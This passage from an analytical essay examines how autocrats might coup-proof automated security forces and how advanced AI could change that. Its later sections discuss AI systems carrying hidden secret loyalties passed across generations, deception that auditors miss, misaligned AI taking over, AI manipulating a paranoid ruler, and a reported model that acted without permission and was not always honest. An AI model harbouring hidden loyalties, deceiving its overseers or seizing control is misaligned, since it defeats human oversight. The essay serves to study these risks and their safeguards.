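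Incompetence also does more damage when the ruler's force is automated. A human army can function under an incompetent general if his colonels correct his mistakes. If incompetent people run the software, the machines may fail, so the ruler has to employ some capable people who could do well without him.

### Purges, rotation and pay

Rulers also protect themselves by dismissing people, or by moving them before they can build a following. This works well against a commander of machines, who loses his force when he loses his access, but dismissing or moving engineers can leave a ruler without skills he needs. After the failed coup of 2016, as De Bruin notes, President Erdoğan of Turkey purged the military. By several estimates, the air force then had fewer than one trained pilot for each fighter jet, and the government asked former pilots to return. Iraq also brought back purged junior officers,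 who were less specialised than pilots, when it needed them for the war with Iran.

Engineers can also remain a threat after they leave, because they still know how the system works and where it is weak. A general, by contrast, is usually much less dangerous once he has lost his army. Arresting a departing engineer may lead other engineers to try to leave, but if the ruler lets him go, a rival can hire him.

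Rotation has similar drawbacks. If an engineer needs eighteen months to learn a system and the ruler moves him after two years, he works at full skill for only six months in each post. Rotation still makes sense for operators, whose jobs take less training, and for senior commanders, who might otherwise come to treat the engineers as their own staff.

A small staff is cheaper to reward. A bonus of 1,000 dollars for each of 50,000 enforcers costs 50 million dollars, while 100,000 dollars for each of 100 controllers costs 10 million. But the controllers can see that the ruler is saving 40 million dollars and can reasonably ask for some of it, and those he can't quickly replace may get it.

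The form of payment also matters. An engineer paid into a foreign bank account keeps the money after a coup, so it gives him little reason to prevent one. Syria had less money than its oil-rich neighbours and rewarded its supporters partly by granting import licences and tolerating smuggling. Security officials who profited from this had to keep their posts to continue. A ruler could offer his engineers something similar, such as shares in a state monopoly that a successor would probably break up, though engineers who can find good jobs abroad may prefer cash.

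Machines might also make it easier to keep armed subordinates content without strengthening them, since a ruler can raise an operator's salary without giving him more machines. But commanders may want bigger fleets as well as bigger salaries, because a bigger fleet gives them a stronger claim on next year's budget.

### Watching the insiders

Gunitsky describes two ways for a ruler to deal with unreliable subordinates, monitoring them and replacing them with automated systems. Zero Trust, China's system for detecting corrupt officials, is an example of monitoring. Subordinates who are only monitored keep their jobs and can resist the monitoring. If the ruler replaces them, he needs other people to maintain the systems that do their work.

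*Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*, Stephen Chen's 2019 article for the South China Morning Post, reports that the Chinese Academy of Sciences developed the system with the Communist Party's disciplinary bodies. The system mapped officials' social ties from the records it compared and looked for signs such as an unusual rise in savings or a relative's bid for a public contract. It alerted the authorities if the estimated chance of corruption passed a set level. Some of the officials it caught from 2012 onwards went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment.

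The experiment covered only 30 counties and cities, about 1 percent of the country's administrative area, in relatively poor regions far from the centres of power. One researcher said these limits were meant to avoid large-scale resistance from bureaucrats, but officials resisted anyway. A disciplinary official in Jiangxi province said nobody was willing to hand over data, although officials usually complied after "a bit of pressure". Some questioned whether a machine had any legal right to see the records. By the time Chen wrote, Mayang county, Li county and the city of Huaihua had all turned the system off, and the researchers had little or no hope of a national version.

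The rollback shows that people under surveillance can sometimes defeat it when they also control the data and decide whether to keep the system. It does not show that autocrats have to give up, because the governments involved were local and there is no sign that Xi Jinping fought to save the pilot. The party has since returned to the idea. *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* (Yang, 2026) reports that the party's disciplinary commission called for a digital system of inspection and supervision in January 2026. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* describes an official in Zhejiang province whom investigators detained in January 2025 after AI flagged problems in several public tenders.

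Zero Trust was also used to look for embezzlement, which leaves traces in bank accounts and property records, and investigators had enough old cases to train the system. Successful coup plotters may leave no such traces, and few rulers have records of many past plots by drone engineers to use as training data.

On the other hand, a system produces fewer of the false alarms that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe when it watches fewer people. With a 1 percent error rate, a system that watches 100 controllers produces about one false alarm per scan. An investigator can look into that case without arresting anyone. But a ruler who treats every alarm as treason will soon frighten the people he relies on.

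Somebody also has to watch the people who run the monitoring. Quinlivan describes how Nazim Kzar, the sole security chief of Iraq's ruling party, attempted a coup in June 1973. Kzar had little political support and organised the plot badly, but he nearly succeeded because no other agency was watching him. Iraq then added more security agencies. China also has to watch its corruption investigators. Their own commission placed 7,817 disciplinary officials under investigation in 2023 and another 3,900 in 2024, according to NewsDay's *Flipside of corruption*.

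A ruler could have two agencies that dislike each other run monitoring systems that watch each other. Each agency would have a reason to expose the other's disloyalty, and perhaps to invent it. Both could also mislead him without conspiring. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that officials may suppress alerts when their leaders demand stability and inflate threats when their leaders demand vigilance, while companies exaggerate how reliable their products are. If both agencies report what he wants to hear, he learns nothing from comparing their reports.

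Records of the software's settings might help more. Since March 2022, China has required platforms whose recommendation systems can sway public opinion to register key details with its internet regulator and to update them when the systems change. A similar register for a ruler's own security software would let him see if an engineer raised the threshold for flagging officers from 70 to 85. He would still need someone he trusted to tell him whether the engineer had a good reason.

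Replacing human watchers with software may also remove many of the ordinary spies who informed on one another. The ruler would then have fewer people who could either betray him or warn him.

### Several keys to one force

Split control requires less courage from loyal people than counterbalancing does. A rival army protects the ruler only if it fights, or at least looks ready to, but someone who shares control of a single force can stop a coup by refusing consent. Split control also suits machines because they can be built to do nothing without the required approvals, whereas a mutinous brigade can usually start its own vehicles.

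A ruler also has to decide how many approvals to require. Suppose he gives five people the power to approve or refuse use of the heaviest machines, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of joining a plot and a 10 percent chance of refusing a genuine order. All these figures are invented.

| Approvals required | Chance that plotters can use the force | Chance that the ruler can use it |
|---|---|---|
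| Any one of five | 41% | More than 99.9% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| All five | 0.001% | 59% |

Requiring three approvals looks much better than either extreme if the approvers decide independently, but people who share a ministry, a home region or a grudge do not. In 1991 the Soviet plotters held two of the three nuclear terminals. A ruler who wants to actually divide control has to choose people who would not trust one another in a plot, and they may also quarrel over ordinary policing.

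If the ruler can override the other five, anyone who can impersonate or coerce him can override them too. Without that power, he has to accept a committee that can veto orders his survival may depend on, and many autocrats spent years getting rid of such committees.

Albrecht and Eibl (2018) argue that the best way to prevent a coup depends on whether elite officers or lower-ranking ones are plotting it. For a force made of machines, it probably also depends on which controllers are plotting. Splitting control makes it harder for a commander to give an unauthorised order, but does much less to stop an engineer from disabling the machines, which may require nobody else's approval. A ruler would need separate checks on software changes, and each check would give one more person access to the system.

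### When the crowd moves first

Quinlivan observes that an army threatens a regime by acting against it, while a security service can destroy one by failing to act. A machine force that both guards the palace and controls the streets could endanger the ruler in either way. Machines that do nothing when there is any doubt are the safest in a coup, but the same inaction may bring the ruler down in a revolt.

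The figures for five people above assume that each refuses a genuine order 10 percent of the time, but officials may be more likely to refuse an order to kill thousands of protesters. If each person's chance of refusing is 40 percent, the chance of getting three approvals falls from 99 to 68 percent, even if they still decide independently. Three refusals are enough to stop the force, whereas the ruler in the earlier example could survive refusals by 20,000 of his 50,000 enforcers. A ruler who bought machines partly to avoid depending on soldiers' consciences now depends on those of five officials. He can choose these five more carefully than he could choose 50,000, but they know exactly how much each refusal matters.

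Delay can be as harmful to the ruler as refusal. Suppose a crowd of 5,000 doubles every two hours and the machines can disperse at most 40,000 people, so the ruler has six hours to act. A single commander who needs an hour to act would face about 7,000 people. If three agencies spend eight hours arguing over whose machines should go, or checking that the order is genuine, they would face 80,000. They might take that long because someone has warned them that plotters could use a protest as an excuse to move machines into the capital.

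Human forces with divided commands have had similar trouble. Quinlivan cites the Iraqi army's chief of staff, who said that the Republican Guard had invaded Kuwait in 1990 without his knowledge. That operation succeeded because the regime had planned it, but a regime facing a revolt has little time to plan. Greitens gives another reason for slowness in a passage quoted in *Dictatorships and the coercive dilemma* (2017), where she argues that police designed to control the public are better at noticing and answering new threats than police designed to prevent coups. Machines could supply some of the intelligence that a narrow, divided police lacks. But if the rival agencies pool their cameras and records on one platform, the ruler then has to worry about the platform's engineers.

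A ruler can also lose the provinces while protecting himself in the capital. Powell (2017) argues that coup-proofing is most problematic when a leader is reluctant to send his protective forces away from the capital, and that it can then make civil war more likely. In Iraq in 1991, revolt spread from Basra to Karbala in six days, while Saddam kept at least two Republican Guard brigades in the Baghdad area. Baghdad stayed quiet and he survived, so keeping them there may well have been right. He could do this because the revolt took days to spread and he had other units to send against it afterwards. A ruler who has only one fleet of machines and faces protests in ten cities at once might have neither the time nor the other units.

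The methods do not all slow a response equally. The table gives a rough judgement for a partly automated force.

| Method | Protection against insiders | Likely cost when crowds move |
|---|---|---|
| Rival fleets | Good only if staff and software are separate | Agencies argue over who should act |
| Kin and co-ethnics | Good for commanders and operators, poor for engineers | Machines break down more often |
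| Purges and rotation | Good against commanders, risky with engineers | New staff make mistakes |
| Pay and privilege | Cheap, but demands can grow | Staff may ask for more during a revolt |
| Surveillance of insiders | Good if someone can check the system | Staff wait for approval to avoid suspicion |
| Split control | Good against a lone commander | A few refusals stop the force |

As a compromise, the ruler could let local commanders use light equipment, such as drones with tear gas, and require several approvals only for weapons that could take a palace. Commanders could then respond quickly to most protests. But the approvals would delay the heavy machines in the case the ruler fears most, when a crowd is too big for tear gas and he needs them at once. Light machines may also be dangerous in a coup if a plotter has enough of them.

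Delay could cancel much of the safety a ruler gains from split control. In the earlier survival example, which ignored delay, a ruler with split control could automate everything and face a yearly risk of 4 percent, because plotters found his machines hard to use. The ruler with the original figures, who automated half his force, faced 6.5 percent. If divided command adds a 2 percent yearly chance that the machines arrive too late to control a crowd, the risk with split control rises to 6 percent. If it adds 3 percent, the risk rises to 7 percent, which is higher than the other ruler's.

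## Whether full automation would end the exchange

A ruler who divides control of his machines among several people still depends on those people. At the fourth step of automation, where the force maintains and updates itself, he could in principle do without them. Machines would choose the targets, repair the drones and write the next version of the software, so no staff would remain who could turn the machines against him.

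### The case that a ruler could need nobody

The strongest case that the ruler would then escape both dangers comes from *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought published in April 2025. They write mostly about people who might seize power, including in democracies, but they say their account applies to autocracies too. They have in mind AI systems far more capable than any that existed when they wrote, which would surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and could control robots that fully replace soldiers and manual workers.

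Davidson and colleagues argue that AI systems could replace a dictator's soldiers, civil servants and workers and have *singular loyalty*, meaning open obedience to one person regardless of the law or institutional rules. Such soldiers would not refuse to fire, such engineers would not conspire, and strikes would achieve little because machines could do the strikers' work. The ruler could even replace the allies who helped him to power.

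The ruler might not need taxpayers either. Governments that live off oil or minerals often become less accountable to their citizens, and Davidson and colleagues think that revenue from taxing AI companies could have a similar effect. They also cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour, including its purchase price, and that mass production could bring this below $1. Running 50,000 robots around the clock would cost about $7.9 billion a year at $18 an hour and about $440 million at $1, which many autocrats could afford. But these prices are for hardware, and building a robot that could do everything a police officer does would also require large technical advances.

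If this is right, the earlier invented example of how much to automate leaves out the best option. In that example, full automation removed the risk of mass defection but left the ruler with an 8 percent yearly risk of a coup. Without controllers or generals to plot against him, that risk could fall almost to zero. A ruler who would otherwise stop at half automation would then have a reason to automate fully, provided he could survive the dangerous period in between.

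The argument that full automation would end the exchange is more convincing about refusal to obey orders than about coup plots. A machine has no relatives in the crowd and no obvious reason to refuse an order. But whether it would keep obeying the ruler depends on who made it and how it behaves in untested situations.

### Three risk factors, seen from the palace

Davidson and colleagues name three ways advanced AI makes coups more likely: singular loyalty, secret loyalty, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems. An autocrat could use any of these to remove the remaining limits on his power, but someone else could also use one to oust him.

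Singular loyalty seems to solve the ruler's problem as long as the machines are loyal to him. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, a country trains military robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which takes priority. They worry that the robots would carry out illegal orders. An autocrat would also worry that "head of state" is an office someone else can take. When doctors declared Tunisia's president, Bourguiba, unfit in 1987, machines loyal to the presidency would have immediately started obeying his successor, Ben Ali, while machines loyal to Bourguiba personally might have arrested Ben Ali. Ministers and generals also have reasons to want their own departments' machines to obey them first. If a ruler allowed this, his interior minister could end up with a force more loyal to the minister than any human police had been.

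Davidson and colleagues think the head of an AI project is the person most likely to make AI systems secretly loyal. He could replace his employees with systems that openly obey him, then have those systems build others that obey him secretly. Each generation could pass the loyalty on until it reached the army's systems. There is little evidence that this is possible today. By 2025, researchers had built demonstration systems that hid their aims, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. Davidson and colleagues thought it would still be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent system without anyone noticing, but they expect it to become much easier once AI does most AI research, because few humans will be watching.

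An autocrat could use machines that are secretly loyal to him against his own colleagues. If he shares power with a ruling party, he might supply machines that are officially under its central committee's control but actually obey him.

Exclusive access means that a few people have much more capable AI than everyone else. Davidson and colleagues expect this partly because the most advanced systems are becoming expensive to develop, and partly because a project whose AI could improve itself might pull far ahead of its rivals. An autocrat with exclusive access could use it to outmanoeuvre his ministers, but he needs someone to run the project. In another of the report's scenarios, the director of a national AI project fears that defence officials will misuse his work. He makes the later systems secretly loyal to himself, and deposes the president when the president tries to escalate a foreign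 conflict. The director is driven at first by fear rather than ambition, so a ruler could not rule out this outcome by appointing someone unambitious.

### Trusting the people who built the machines

Full automation removes the people who work with the machines every day. But whoever built the first machines, or told the ruler that they were safe, could keep power over him long after leaving his service if the machines were secretly loyal to that person.

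Years of good behaviour would not reassure a careful ruler, because a secretly loyal system would also behave well until its real master called on it. Davidson and colleagues worry that the people checking a system may have weaker AI than the people who built it, or may not see enough of how it was trained, though they do not claim that hidden loyalties must be harder to find than to create. Most autocrats would have both weaker AI and too little information about the training, because they would have to buy from abroad. According to the Davidson report, every leading developer in April 2025 was based in the United States.

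Suppose a ruler thinks there is a 5 percent chance that his new force has a hidden loyalty, and his inspectors find four out of five hidden loyalties (both figures invented). If they find nothing, the chance falls to about 1 percent. If a second team that works in a different way also finds nothing, it falls to about 0.2 percent. But if the second team would miss everything the first one missed, the chance stays at about 1 percent.

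A real ruler would not know how many hidden loyalties his inspectors miss. He could estimate this by having one team build test systems with hidden loyalties and counting how many another team finds. Davidson and colleagues recommend a similar test of a project's defences, in which a team tries to insert secret loyalties. An autocrat who did this would be employing people with practice in creating the hidden loyalties he fears.

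He could also use AI to check the machines, but a checking system from the same builder might share the same hidden loyalty. Davidson and colleagues make this point about a country with a single dominant AI project, where nobody could rely on the project's audits of its own systems. Several projects of similar ability could monitor one another's systems, but a ruler who wants that protection has to tolerate several powerful project heads instead of one he knows well.

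A builder who could secretly control a fully automated force would be more dangerous than the engineers of a partly automated one, who need a general's troops to take power. No human units could resist him, and he would need no accomplices, so nobody could inform on him.

The ruler might plan to imprison or kill the builder when the work is finished, because the builder is the last person who could control the ruler. A builder who expects this has a strong reason to protect himself while he still can. A hidden loyalty would be one way to do it, so the ruler's plan might give the builder a motive he did not have before.

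### When the machines themselves are disloyal

Even machines that are not secretly loyal to another person may disobey a ruler. Researchers call an AI system *misaligned* if it pursues goals its makers did not intend. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists a takeover by misaligned AI separately from a takeover by the people who control AI, and a ruler has to avoid both. Davidson and colleagues think that someone could stage a coup with AI systems without knowing they were misaligned, and might hold power until the systems took it. They consider this less likely with obviously misaligned systems, because fewer people would try to use them. Misaligned systems that seem obedient are therefore more dangerous to a ruler than those that are obviously misaligned.

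In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with the magazine Noema, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that dictators have particular reason to fear AI. He points out that no Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, but powerful subordinates assassinated, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. In his view, a dictator who adopts advanced AI acquires a subordinate more powerful than himself. The AI may not even need an army to take control, because when one person holds all the power, whoever controls that person controls the state. Harari thinks autocrats are easy to manipulate because they tend to be paranoid. Courtiers have manipulated them for centuries, and he expects an AI system to find it very easy. He advises rulers such as Vladimir Putin and Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro not to rush.

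Rome is weak evidence about revolutions, since it had no democratic movement that could have started one. Svolik's count of how modern autocrats fell supports Harari better, because most of them fell to insiders. It is less clear that paranoia makes a ruler easy to manipulate. A paranoid ruler might believe an adviser who says his generals are plotting, but he might also distrust the adviser.

Whether one ruler is an easier target than many decision-makers depends on how persuasive the AI is. Suppose it has a 30 percent chance of talking any one person into a disastrous decision, and has to persuade each person separately. Its chance of winning over a majority of a nine-person committee is then only about 10 percent, so a lone ruler is the easier target. If its chance with each person is 80 percent, its chance of winning a majority rises to about 98 percent, and the committee becomes the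 easier target. Requiring all nine to agree would lower that to about 13 percent. If AI is as persuasive as Harari fears, having more decision-makers will protect a country only if enough of them have to consent.

Another part of Harari's argument is stronger. He describes a dictatorship as a network in which information flows to a single centre. In his view, the Soviet Union failed partly because the people at the centre could not process all the information. AI might be able to, but it will still make mistakes, and a dictatorship has no independent courts, free press or real elections to correct them. Human subordinates sometimes correct a ruler's mistakes, for instance by being slow to carry out an order he gave in a panic. If he replaces them with machines that obey at once, he may not have time to reconsider such an order.

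Developers also still struggle to make AI systems keep to their instructions. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, in September 2026 OpenAI held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission and had not always been honest about its actions. OpenAI released a successor in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The company's head of safety systems described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and keeping it from giving up on difficult tasks. A ruler would face a harsher version of this trade-off, because he may lose the capital if his machines stop to ask permission, and they may massacre people he wanted to spare if they don't.

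### After the ruler

A ruler will still die even if his machines obey him perfectly, and automating his security force does not reduce his risk of dying or becoming unfit to rule. If that risk is 3 percent a year for a 70-year-old (an invented figure), it is about 26 percent over ten years.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that the leaders of a successful coup could stay in power indefinitely by having AI systems preserve and pursue their goals far into the future. It is more plausible that the goals would last that long than that the leaders would, because once a ruler dies, the systems have to obey an heir, whoever holds his office, or the instructions he left behind.

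If the machines are set to obey a named heir when the ruler dies, the heir immediately gains control of the whole force. A ruler with a fully automated force has few supporters for an heir to reassure, so he loses much of the benefit that Kokkonen and Sundell saw in naming one, but he still faces the danger of an impatient heir. That danger may even be greater, because an heir who killed the ruler would no longer have to win over the army and the nobles afterwards.

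The ruler could refuse to name an heir. This might protect him while he lived, because nobody would inherit the machines by killing him. But it would endanger everyone around him when he died, because the machines might then obey only a builder who had secretly made them loyal to himself. The ruler could also name an heir in secret, so that the heir had no reason to hasten his death. That works only if the people who set up the system cannot find out the name and none of his sons is confident enough in a guess to act on it.

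If the machines obey whoever holds the office, somebody has to decide when the ruler is no longer fit to hold it, which is the weakness Ben Ali's coup exposed. If a few doctors can make that decision, a plotter needs the cooperation of only those doctors. If nobody can, the machines may go on obeying a ruler with dementia, and therefore whoever can influence him.

The machines could instead follow the dead ruler's instructions. These would not cover every war, famine or quarrel among his relatives, so the machines would have to interpret them. After a few decades, it would be hard to say that he was still ruling rather than the machines. His family and ministers could not change what the machines did unless he had given them that power, and if he had, they would fight over it.

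As-Salih Ayyub's mamluks were loyal to him but not to his son. A ruler could build machines designed to obey his son after his own death, but he would not be alive to see whether they did.

### Controllers who see their replacement coming

Before reaching full automation, the ruler has to get through a period when he still depends on his controllers but they can see that he soon will not. This creates a *commitment problem*, in which someone would gain from making a promise but cannot make it believable, because everyone knows he will later have a reason to break it. The ruler would like to promise his controllers a comfortable retirement, but once the machines can run without them, they can no longer hurt him for breaking the promise, and no independent court will make him keep it.

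Suppose taking power is worth 1 to a group of controllers, a coup would succeed 40 percent of the time, and failure is worth 0. A coup is then worth 0.4 to them. Their present position is worth 0.5 if they keep it, but only 0.2 if the ruler replaces them next year. They stay loyal if they expect to keep their jobs. Once they think the chance of replacement is above one in three, a coup becomes the better choice, even though they were content with the ruler and he has not changed how he treats them.

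Paying them in advance helps less than it seems to. If the money stays in the country, the ruler can take it back once he no longer needs them, but if he pays it into accounts abroad, they keep it even if they rebel. A foreign bank could hold the money and release it only if the ruler was still in office on a set date. This would work only if both sides trusted the bank and the ruler could not stop the payment.

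The ruler therefore has a reason to hide his plans. This is difficult when the people he wants to replace know better than he does what the machines can do, and may be building them. They can learn little from his silence, because any ruler with such a plan would also be silent. The janissaries killed Osman II over what may have been only a rumour that he meant to replace them.

The ruler could also hurry, leaving the controllers less time to act. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while people would think and negotiate no faster than before. In one of its thought experiments, the Cuban missile crisis happens ten times faster, so it lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader. Such speed might favour the ruler, since plotters need time to sound one another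 out, but he would also have less time to check whether the new machines worked and were loyal. Davidson and colleagues expect crises to lead to this kind of rushed deployment, with too little scrutiny.

Replacing controllers gradually may be safer for the ruler. If a coup needs 20 of his 100 controllers and he dismisses ten a month, enough remain after eight months but not after nine. They would do best to act early, while they are strong, but each may hope to be among the last to go or one of the few he keeps, and the ruler can encourage that hope in all of them. This should work better with operators who barely know one another than with engineers who have worked together for years.

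Davidson and colleagues illustrate the danger that a threatened controller will move first, but they do not test it. In one scenario, the project director deposes his president, and in another, the head of an AI company has his robots build an army of small drones when the government tries to break up his monopoly. De Bruin's finding that new security forces provoke coup attempts is indirect evidence that threatened controllers would act this way, though the officers she studied faced only a rival force and a smaller budget. Controllers who were about to become unnecessary would have more to lose, but they might also be much easier to divide.

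### Safeguards a ruler might accept

Machines might conceivably help with the commitment problem. A ruler who cannot bind himself through courts could accept an automated force that refuses to arrest retired controllers or seize their property, even on his orders. The controllers would need good evidence that the force did not secretly obey him. They would also have to demand such a force while he still needed them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues, about whole societies, that agreements to share power after advanced AI arrives are feasible only if people start work on them beforehand.

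Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards that would bind leaders in this way. They want rules about what AI systems may do, technical measures to enforce the rules, and several independent overseers with enough information and authority to step in. AI systems should obey the law and refuse to help anyone stage a coup or insert a secret loyalty into an AI system. No single person should be able to direct enough military machines to seize power, so large operations might need approval from several officials, and a court might be able to veto them. Davidson and colleagues designed these proposals for democracies but think many of the principles apply elsewhere.

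An autocrat would find some of them attractive, because he is a possible victim of a coup as well as a possible plotter. The table gives a rough judgement of how attractive each would be to him.

| Safeguard | What it protects him from | Why he might resist it |
|---|---|---|
| Audits for secret loyalties | A builder with a hidden hold on the force | Auditors could also find systems that secretly obey him |
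| Machines from several independent AI projects | One project head who controls everything | It costs more and creates several powerful project heads |
| Approval by several officials | A general or minister who acts alone | He would need their approval too |
| Systems that obey the law and refuse to help with coups | Insiders who order an illegal takeover | He could not break his own laws without changing them first |
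| A ban on using autonomous weapons against citizens | Machines that attack his supporters | He would need human enforcers against crowds |
| An off-switch in human hands | Machines that disobey everyone | Whoever holds the switch can disarm him |

The ruler would probably adopt the audits and the security measures, and exempt himself wherever he could. But some of these safeguards cannot work if he is exempt. If only he can switch the machines off, nobody can stop them once he is dead or cut off from them. Giving someone else that power creates a controller who could disable the force during a revolt. The ban on domestic use, which Davidson and colleagues propose only tentatively, would bring back the soldiers who might refuse to fire.

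Any check on the machines that relies on human judgement therefore restores some of the ruler's dependence on people, which full automation was supposed to end. It's hard to see how he could have machines that nobody else can stop and also have people who would stop them if they turned against him. He could use other machines to do the checking, but then he would need a reason to trust those.

Davidson and colleagues hope that even powerful leaders will support strong safeguards, because nobody knows in advance who will be in a position to seize power. This reasoning is weakest for a sitting autocrat, who already holds power. His ministers and generals do not know which of them would win a struggle, so they have better reasons to want safeguards that bind everyone, including him. They can insist on this only while he still needs them. An ageing ruler with a young son might also support such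 safeguards, since machines that refuse to help usurpers could protect the boy from the generals after his father's death. But the ruler would have to accept, in his own lifetime, a security force that could refuse his orders.
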